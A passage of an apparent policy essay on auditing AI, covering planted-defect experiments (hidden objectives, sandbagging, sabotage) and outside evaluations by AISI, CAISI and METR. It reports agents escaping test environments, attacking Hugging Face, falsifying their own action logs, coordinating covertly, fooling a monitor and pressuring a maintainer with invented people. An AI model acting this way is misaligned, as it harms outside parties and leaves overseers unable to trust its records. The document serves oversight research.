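In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 new applications over three months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also selected more people for investigation than caseworkers did, but it didn't find more problems. The city abandoned it after spending roughly €500,000.

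The developers had full access and technical skill, and they sincerely wanted to find bias, but their attempt to correct it still failed on new applicants. They had not foreseen this from inspecting the model and rerunning old cases. The city discovered the failure by running a limited trial and measuring the results, and it was willing to stop. Its advisory council of welfare recipients and their advocates had opposed the project from early on. They doubted that the city should rank applicants by suspicion at all, and a successful trial would not have removed that doubt.

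## Controlled tests of auditors with different access and tools

Nobody knows how many faults the audited hiring, welfare and health algorithms had, so it is impossible to tell how many the audits missed. Researchers can measure how many faults auditors miss by planting the faults themselves. One group trains a known defect into a model, keeps it secret from the auditors and scores their reports. If the group also gives the auditors some sound models, it can count false alarms as well as false assurances.

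The auditors in these experiments have no client to please and need no legal power to get access. The results therefore depend mostly on skill, access and tools. Field audits rarely separate the effects of these factors from the effect of independence. In the formula for defects removed, the experiments measure the probability that an auditor finds a defect, but not whether the auditor reports it or the developer fixes it.

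### Access to the training data

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test involving four teams of researchers. Another group at the company had trained a version of its Claude 3.5 Haiku model to pursue a hidden aim: to get high marks from the automated grader that developers use in training, even when this made its answers worse. The group had taught the model 52 supposed weaknesses of such graders and trained it not to admit that it was exploiting them. To succeed, a team had to name the aim and list the weaknesses.

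Three teams succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. The successful teams found a small set of training documents that described the graders' weaknesses, and could then read the list of weaknesses or ask the model for it. This supports Casper and colleagues' argument that auditors need material about how a model was made as well as the model itself.

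The best team needed one researcher for 90 minutes. That researcher used a sparse autoencoder, a white-box tool that splits a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, and followed a suspicious concept to the relevant training documents. Anthropic then tried the same query in a simple search tool that ranks training documents by how closely their meaning matches the query, and it found the documents just as well. An auditor with the training data and a search tool would not have needed the model's weights for that step.

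The white-box tool did better when the researchers were trying to find the cause of a single odd answer. Searching the data for similar text turned up only harmless documents on the same subject, while the autoencoder identified concepts related to the graders' weaknesses. The researchers switched those concepts on and off inside the model and confirmed that they caused the odd answer. This could help a developer correct a fault as well as find it.

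Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. If one of the four teams had failed for an unrelated reason, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without the data. The teams also had different levels of access to the model. Real faults may not come with a handful of documents that explain them. The hypothetical lender's training data were correct, so searching them would not reveal that its code multiplied fortnightly pay by 24.

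### Good tools in unskilled hands

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an AI agent that starts each investigation afresh. The agent was given 56 models, made by training each of 14 hidden behaviours into a model in four different ways. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in most conversations, while others appeared only with a particular subject or type of user. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could then make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right.

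| Tools added to ordinary chat | Investigations that found the hidden behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a second AI model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Raw text completion or similar, with the agent writing its own prompts | about 35% |
| Results from an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

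The March 2026 summary by Sheshadri and colleagues gives slightly different figures of about 37% for ordinary chat and more than 50% for the best tools.

The most successful tool needed only black-box access. A second AI model wrote many varied openings, and the model under test continued them as plain text instead of replying as a chat assistant. These continuations often revealed material that the model had learned not to mention as an assistant.

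White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. An oversight body that tested its methods only on easy cases could therefore become far too confident in them.

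Tools that produced good evidence often failed to help the agent, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest three reasons. First, the agent often did not use them. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the investigations that offered it. Second, tools could distract it. When it read the red-teaming program's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with ordinary chat alone, and in half of these investigations it used its questions to test theories taken from the summaries. It found some behaviours more often this way but missed others that it usually found by itself. Third, the agent sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. In one case the summaries described a model's hidden behaviour directly, and the agent mistook it for another fault.

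These are failures of judgment that more access would not have fixed. They fit the evidence from factory audits, where courses in practical auditing skills raised the number of violations auditors recorded but graduate degrees made no clear difference. However, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025 with a fixed limit on length. A human expert or one of the much stronger AI models of late 2026 might use the same tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow. The scoring was also generous because every model had a hidden behaviour and wrong guesses were not penalised, so the experiment does not show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

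A newer white-box tool has done at least as well as the black-box ones. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. An agent with the add-on succeeded in 59% of AuditBench investigations, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. The lead may be smaller, since the AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for its own best tool. The add-on also takes far more resources. The team trained it on about 600 versions of the same base model, each with a known behaviour, and using it requires the ability to modify the model's weights. A developer could do this more easily than an outside auditor.

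### Evidence lost in a summary

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to work against Anthropic when helping with its own tasks, and two were sound. An automated agent put the models through about 700 scenarios and produced about 2,100 transcripts, each with a score and a short summary. It then wrote a report on each model. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to decide which models were defective.

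The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of a defect above 97% for each of the three defective models and below 50% for each sound one. The automated reports and average scores revealed only one of the three defective models.

The agent had seen the evidence against the other two. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but this disappeared when it combined thousands of them, possibly because all five models, including the sound ones, also misbehaved in many other, erratic ways. Suppose that a model has 2,000 transcripts, that most score 3 out of 10 for misconduct, and that ten contain clear proof and score 10:

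average score = (1,990 × 3 + 10 × 10) ÷ 2,000 = 3.04

The average score would look normal, but anyone who read the ten highest-scoring transcripts would see the proof at once. The human auditor did roughly that. Pooled selection rates at pymetrics similarly hid the gaps between jobs.

An oversight body that sees only a developer's summary could therefore approve a defective model, even if the developer tested it thoroughly and summarised the results in good faith. The right to pull raw transcripts might prevent this without any new testing, which is a point in favour of process checks that sample records. Whoever reads the samples would still need some technical depth, because most of the incriminating transcripts involved coding and the reader would have to tell deliberate damage from a clumsy repair.

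The human's success also depended on the agent. No person could have held 2,100 test conversations in two hours, and the researcher used the scores to choose which ones to open. The task was fairly easy in one respect, because nobody had trained the defective models to hide what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues expect models that make only subtle mistakes, or that notice they are being tested, to be much harder to catch.

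### Concealed defects and false alarms

Auditors did far worse when the people who planted the defects tried to fool them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest among researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability by doing worse on some tests than they could have. The other three did not, but two of those had odd habits that made them look suspicious.

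The auditors had the models' weights and 160 working hours, but could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly, catching one defective model, missing the other and wrongly suspecting all three sound ones. They wrote that they were confident only one model should go into use, and it was the defective model they had missed. Approving all five without examining them would have been correct for three, but would have given false assurance about the other two.

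The auditors missed the model partly because they did not know which of their methods to trust. A white-box test for deception had correctly flagged it, but they gave the test little weight because it also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives.

The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They gave a model one worked example of a task and checked whether its performance jumped, which would suggest it had been hiding an ability. This exposed the defective model they had missed, and they cleared one of the sound ones. But they withdrew their correct suspicion of the other defective model because they ran out of time to try the method on the one task where it was underperforming. They ended with two correct answers out of five. When the researchers tried the method on that task after the contest, the model's score rose by 35 percentage points.

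Taylor and colleagues do not estimate general success rates, because they tested only one team of auditors on a few models. They also suspect that the auditors exaggerated their confidence because the rules rewarded it. In the contest, training on a single example restored the hidden abilities of both defective models, though it also improved some sound ones. Developers may therefore be able to remove this kind of defect without first working out which models have it.

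### Models with a narrow purpose

Most oversight bodies will deal mainly with simpler AI, such as models that predict loan defaults or illness. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability. They made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in predicted risk with no medical reason. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times and could see only its predictions.

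The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, typically in 16 minutes. All three misses were on the same model, whose reversed risk factor had the smallest effect of those the researchers reversed. Seeing the weights made little difference to how well the auditor described two neural networks. *Computation, not weight access* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reported a similar result with simulated networks. AI auditors in that study did as well without the weights as with them, provided they had a tool for running calculations.

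This is the best evidence that black-box access can be enough. It does not contradict the case for white-box access to chatbots, because a model with 25 defined inputs gives an auditor much less to search than one that accepts any text. The auditor's instructions also listed the three kinds of flaw to look for. A script that the researchers wrote with the same knowledge, plus a list of established risk factors, found all 24 flaws. The flaws were also large. In the copies that underestimated a group's risk, the change lowered a predicted 20% chance of death to about 8%.

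The AI auditor also raised many false or trivial alarms. It reported 1,089 problems that the researchers could check, and 60% failed the check they had set in advance. Most of the failures were real features of the model that were too small to pass. But 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. In 21 of 24 audits of models with no planted flaw, the auditor reported at least one problem. A regulator that treated every report as a finding would overwhelm firms. But when the auditor found a planted flaw, it almost always listed that flaw first, so a person could start there and use a program to check the rest.

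The same method could miss the hypothetical lender's error, which is in the code that prepares the model's inputs. Even if the auditor queried the whole system, a mispricing of half a percentage point might be too small to stand out among dozens of other reports.

### Natural defects and paper-only audits

Planted defects may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training may leave traces that make a planted behaviour easier to find, while Taylor and colleagues warn that people who set out to deceive auditors may produce defects that are harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool that helps auditors find planted behaviours would help as much with natural ones.

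Some early evidence covers natural defects. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) gave models a little training on examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small part of each model change. Models that already had the behaviour in hidden form picked it up faster. The method distinguished models with planted behaviours from matched models without them when ten standard prompting attacks could not. It also worked on openly available models that nobody had tampered with. In one, it detected the model's known tendency to claim it had run code when it had not.

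The method requires the auditor to guess the behaviour, but not what triggers it. Some services already let customers train a model without seeing its weights. A developer could offer the method through a similar service, which might give an auditor some of the benefits of white-box access without the weights leaving the company. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

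The auditors in all these experiments were researchers or AI agents. Nobody has run such a test with a regulator's staff, who may know less about AI models but more about how firms present themselves.

No one has given one group of auditors a model with a planted defect and another group only the model's paperwork. These experiments therefore compare only kinds of technical examination, and cannot show how many of the same defects a process check would have caught.

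The closest thing to a paper-only test is Marino, Hunter and colleagues' *AIReg-Bench* (2025). An AI model wrote 120 extracts from the technical documentation of fictional high-risk systems, and was instructed to include a breach of the EU's AI Act in about two-thirds of them. Six people with legal training, three for each extract, rated how likely the system was to comply on a scale from 1 to 5. Their agreement scored 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They reached opposite conclusions about one extract on credit scoring, which received a 1 and two 5s.

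AI models could imitate these judgments fairly well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median rating on 113 of the 120 extracts, which suggests that AI could make document reviews much cheaper. But some models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini rated 54% of the extracts above the experts' median, which risks giving false assurance.

Marino and colleagues treat the experts' ratings as correct, so the benchmark measures agreement with the experts, not how many breaches they missed. There was also no working system behind the documents. The writer put each breach in the text, where a careful reader could find it, whereas the hypothetical lender's records contain only faint clues to its error.

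## What government institutes and outside evaluators have found at frontier developers

Most published outside examinations of frontier developers come from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and METR, the non-profit that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody planted faults to test these evaluators, so the share of real faults they found is unknown. But their work shows whether companies fixed the faults they reported, and how much more the evaluators learned when companies gave them more access.

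### Access by agreement

In early 2024 AISI began testing models before their release, and by that May it had more than 30 technical researchers. It has since tested, sometimes jointly with CAISI, models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, persuade people and sabotage safety research. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and reports that both companies gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. CAISI's agreement with OpenAI is also voluntary. Under such agreements, neither institute can make a company hand over a model or fix a fault.

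The European Commission's AI Office has much stronger powers. It can fine developers that withhold information and obtain the same access that their employees have. To use that access, it needs people who know what to look for. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR gives the Office technical support. Some of the Office's expertise therefore comes from a non-profit with no legal powers.

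METR depends on donors and on the companies' cooperation. It took no payment from OpenAI or Anthropic for its 2026 investigations but accepted free use of their models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

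Gyges is right that outside evaluators lack the authority of bank supervisors, whom a bank cannot dismiss. The criticism that evaluators are too close to developers is harder to judge. METR has published conclusions that were awkward for both Anthropic and OpenAI, but outsiders cannot know what it would have written if it had not depended on developers to invite it back.

### Flaws that OpenAI fixed

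The quickest known repair followed CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and other software on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws in the product in July 2025. OpenAI had given CAISI's team early access, which helped them understand how the product was built before they attacked the released version.

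At first CAISI thought the flaws were harmless because OpenAI's other protections seemed to block any attack that used them. After further testing, its experts got past those protections by combining the flaws with a way of misleading the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

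An examiner with the same access who found the same two flaws but stopped after the first round would have given false assurance. The team needed expertise in both computer security and AI agents to see how the flaws could be combined. A process check could have established that OpenAI had a security team and a way to receive reports, which presumably helped it respond quickly, but it would have been very unlikely to reveal this attack.

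AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, from May to August 2025, trying to get past the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping people misuse biology. OpenAI let AISI use prototypes of those safeguards and versions of its models with some restrictions removed. It also let AISI read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor for misuse, and switched off individual safeguards so AISI could test the others separately. The teams met roughly every week. When AISI found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguard and AISI tried again.

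This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Different reports led OpenAI to change its software, change how it enforced its rules, or retrain the programs that detect misuse. AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that worked against all the safeguards, and developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

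By switching safeguards off one at a time, AISI could see which of them had blocked a request, which black-box access would have hidden. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures AISI found would have been much harder for malicious users to find without this access. The access is therefore useful for fixing safeguards, but the number of failures AISI reported overstates how easily an outsider could have found them.

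CAISI's team found the two flaws, reported them and saw them corrected, which covers all three stages in the formula for defects removed. However, OpenAI is the source for nearly all of these details. AISI confirms the collaboration and the access, but refers readers to the companies for its findings. OpenAI chose which examples to publish, and it does not say how many of AISI's reports led to no change or how serious each one was. OpenAI also had other groups test its biological safeguards for more than 5,000 hours, and it does not say which faults only AISI found.

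OpenAI also had good reason to fix these faults, since a security hole in a popular product is embarrassing and patching it evidently took little effort. A finding that would delay a release by six months, or show that a company had crossed one of its own risk thresholds, would be a much harder test of voluntary cooperation.

### Expert reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes risk reports explaining why it believes its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews parts of them. Some of these reviews resemble a process check by technical experts, because METR judges the evidence Anthropic supplies instead of testing the model again.

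In May 2026 METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February report on the risk that a model could automate research and development. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too broadly worded, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed out that AI could add to the risk by substantially speeding up research well before it could do all of the research by itself.

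METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do the research, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any important field since its release. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. A review of the documents alone would therefore probably have produced what METR believes is a false alarm.

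METR had reached a similar result in an earlier review of Anthropic's report on whether the same model might sabotage its work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several steps in the argument weak. It noted some minor misconduct that Anthropic's tests had missed, which suggested that there might be more. METR also thought Anthropic's results could have been less reliable because models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

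METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report with very different access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal version of the report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. METR also had extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

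*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public statements with the private report that METR could read. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private report, its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one important indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

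METR had to understand the indicator to make this calculation, but it did not have to test a model, because the private report already contained both the figures and Anthropic's doubts. This supports giving examiners access to internal documents, which can reveal uncertainty that a company leaves out of its public statements. Even a highly skilled examiner could not have discovered the contents of the private report from the public one.

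### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The review of automated research was part of a larger project, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, they studied internal data on models' performance, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees.

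METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

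Readers cannot check much of this reasoning and have to trust METR's judgment instead, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. The agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had removed important evidence and describe it in general terms.

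The project was also small next to an ordinary bank inspection. The Bank of Italy sent about five inspectors to each small mutual bank for an average of 66 days:

Bank of Italy: 5 × 66 = 330 person-days

METR at Anthropic: 2.5 × 79 = about 198 person-days

The second figure is the number of calendar days from METR's start to its finish. METR may have needed less time because it was studying one question, while the Italian inspectors examined a whole loan book. But Anthropic is one of the world's most valuable companies, and a team this size could not have examined its security, safeguards and decisions about releasing models in the same depth.

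### A joint assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without any person's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models wrote down as they worked, and explained how it used and monitored AI internally.

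METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have kept it running if the company had made a serious effort to shut it down. It expected this to change within months as models improved. The report also documented 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, for example by breaking out of test environments or inventing results. METR drew these from public documents, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests.

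One part of the project shows why it helps to test a safeguard as well as check that it exists. METR's *Progress Report* describes how one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. A process check would have confirmed that Anthropic had such software. However, the monitors did not have access to the researcher's own notes and planning, which would have exposed the researcher almost immediately. Because the monitors can read current models' reasoning, METR thought it would be very hard for those models to do the same.

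These results are more informative than a test of one public chatbot, because they include the unreleased models that a company's own staff use. An examiner who sees only released models could misjudge the company as a whole. But the project's terms made favourable results more likely to be published. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without METR disclosing it, so readers cannot tell whether another company took part and withdrew. METR also wrote that its need for good relations with companies affected some of its decisions, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

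### Six days at OpenAI

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave its first account of the break-in at Hugging Face. Its models had been taking ExploitGym, a test of their ability to attack software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions. It called these findings preliminary and did not say how many agents took part or mention that they had worked together.

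Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate through a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible.

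METR also corrected the account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Many agents had received tasks they could not complete in the permitted way, because the test's designers had not realised that some target programs could not be attacked as intended. The designers put the share at 30% to 40%. The agents looked for a way to fool the program that would mark their work, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked and less to steal answers.

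The remedy depends on the cause of the attack. If the agents were mainly trying to get answers, hiding the answers better might have prevented it. If they cheated because their tasks were impossible, a developer also needs to check that its tests are solvable and stop agents from communicating.

Some of the agents also tampered with the records of their actions, acting on the false premise that the marking program would read them. They developed a way to make the records show a different action from the one they had taken. METR found this in about 7% of the records it evaluated, mostly as small and obvious trials. An oversight body that samples an AI system's logs usually assumes the system cannot change them. That assumption was false here, and the examiners needed technical skill to discover this.

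OpenAI published its first account only a day after it had linked the attack to its own agents, so the contrast does not prove that the company would never have found the new facts itself. It had discussed the message boards at a security conference before METR's report appeared, and its staff collected the data that METR used. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on the same day as METR's, drew partly on METR's assessment. Nobody can therefore say how many of the new facts came from METR and how many from OpenAI's continuing work.

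METR's contribution is clearer in its test of whether the evidence was complete. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 records, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. That search would naturally find the attackers and miss agents that had used the message board for other things. After METR raised the problem, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 records of agents that had used the board, some overlapping with the first set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that produced each one. They concluded that agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, though parts of many records were missing.

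A financial auditor might make a similar check by starting from a delivery and looking for the invoice. The idea needs no special knowledge of AI, but carrying it out meant matching cryptic messages to actions in records that often ran to millions of words or word fragments. An examiner who accepted the first 285 records might have described the attack accurately but misjudged its scale.

The investigators could not read all of this themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents. The agents made mistakes that a careful person would probably have avoided. One missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. METR's agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had supplied about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR saw no sign that its own agents lied but could not rule it out. It used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days,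 which OpenAI provided free. An oversight body paying for its own computing would need a large budget for this kind of work.

### What OpenAI left outside the investigation

OpenAI chose the period METR could examine, which ended on 13 July, the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. After that date, the agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* points out that no outsider has independently investigated the most serious of these compromises, on 19 July, when agents took over some of the infrastructure OpenAI was using to test them. METR also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. The investigation shows what many of the agents did, but gives little evidence about whether OpenAI has fixed the causes.

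According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators of serious incidents need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, METR read most of the records and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. It could not use the model responsible for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR also did not study how the behaviour arose in training.

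Legal powers like the AI Office's could help most here. A regulator could set its own dates, ask for the records from 19 July and return to check the repairs. But even a right to the same access as employees might not have been enough to test the main model, because OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use it. The regulator would have needed OpenAI to preserve and restore the model. It is also less clear how far rules for models on the European market would apply to an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release.

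Interviews are a separate problem because even a company that welcomes investigators can leave its staff unsure what they are allowed to say, as the later dismissals at OpenAI showed.

Anthropic discovered one security incident while preparing for METR's investigators. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. In August, while gathering records for METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. METR had not yet analysed anything, so a count of METR's own findings would not include the fourth incident.

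Anthropic also changed its explanation of the first three incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that they thought they were in a simulation. Its researchers later reran parts of the most worrying incident and gave Claude Mythos 5 clearer evidence that its surroundings were real. The model still attacked in most of these versions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

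This is unusually direct evidence that testing can correct a conclusion drawn from records. Anthropic's first explanation relied on what the model had written about its own beliefs, and the company now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. But it acknowledges that highly expert testers with full access had found no warning of misconduct this serious before release. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

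### How much assurance these examinations give

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes Level 1 as roughly the current state, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models. Level 4 would be "treaty-grade", which suggests an audit strong enough for governments that do not trust each other. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

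METR's 2026 projects differed in what it could see and in how much the companies controlled.

| METR's project | What METR could see | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's August section on misalignment | The internal risk report only | Could veto or edit the review, but removed nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and non-public information at four companies | Could withdraw silently or remove non-public details, but not veto the report |
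| Investigation at OpenAI | About 1,300 records, the message board and nine researchers | Set the dates and could remove non-public information |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 employees | Could remove non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

The review of the August section fits Level 1. The other three probably fall between Levels 1 and 2, since they involved much more non-public information and looked beyond a single released model. These placements are approximate because access and independence do not always rise together. METR had more freedom to publish its industry report than its lightweight review, but any company could have left the industry project without readers knowing. None of the four comes close to Level 4. METR says that the industry project was not designed to provide robust accountability.

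CAISI's and AISI's work with OpenAI is hard to place at any assurance level. AISI could manipulate individual safeguards, which is deeper access than METR had to OpenAI's main model in August. But AISI used that access to study one kind of misuse, and the levels are meant to describe confidence in a company's safety more generally. A label such as "Level 2" could mislead readers if an evaluator earned it through deep work on a narrow subject.

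Deeper access also makes evaluators more attractive to thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key in March that gave access to public AI models, and probed its systems in May. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that reads unreleased models' reasoning has to protect that reasoning about as well as the developer does, which will be expensive for small non-profits.

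### The UK institute's own incident

Technical examination can also harm people unconnected to the system under test. In late July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet that targeted real people and organisations.

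Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in the same run. The rates for the two models were therefore:

Mythos 5: 9 of 43 runs = 21%

GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35 runs = 3%

These rates are weak evidence of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and other agents reused material it had left behind. In the most serious case, that agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

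AISI named several causes. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' safeguards to measure what the models could do. It had also misconfigured some tasks, so that agents wrongly believed they could not succeed without breaking the rules, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Nobody was using software to monitor the tests as they ran. The actions began on 25 July, but AISI noticed only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. It then stopped the tests within about an hour.

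These were mainly failures of process, and AISI had enough technical knowledge to have foreseen the danger. In April an AI agent in one of its test environments had identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it. On 21 July AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its tests of cyber ability. On 23 July, two days before the first unsanctioned action, it published lessons from testing the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own agents, but it had no equivalent system for these tests.

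AISI had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It already used tighter network controls in all its other evaluations. A process auditor with little knowledge of AI could have asked why this evaluation was different, who had approved the exception, when they had last reviewed it, and whether anyone had confirmed that the tasks were solvable.

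The auditor would still have needed some technical knowledge to understand that newer models made the old exception dangerous. But AISI's own researchers understood this better than almost anyone. AISI needed a rule requiring it to review its test settings in light of their research, and someone with the authority to stop a test that failed the review.

The same weakness appeared elsewhere that summer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of their cyber ability. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in security tests run by the same outside partner, which had accidentally left internet access open. So three highly skilled organisations, or their contractors, set up tests that reached real targets. Testing is still worth doing, because without it the same behaviour might be discovered only after release. But it carries a risk that process checks do not, and a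 regulator that hires technical examiners would need to review its own procedures too.

AISI responded by requiring staff to justify internet access for each test. It also began introducing live monitoring and extra checks that tasks are solvable, and reviewing past tests for similar behaviour. It said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review, which would give the institute some of the outside scrutiny it applies to companies. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

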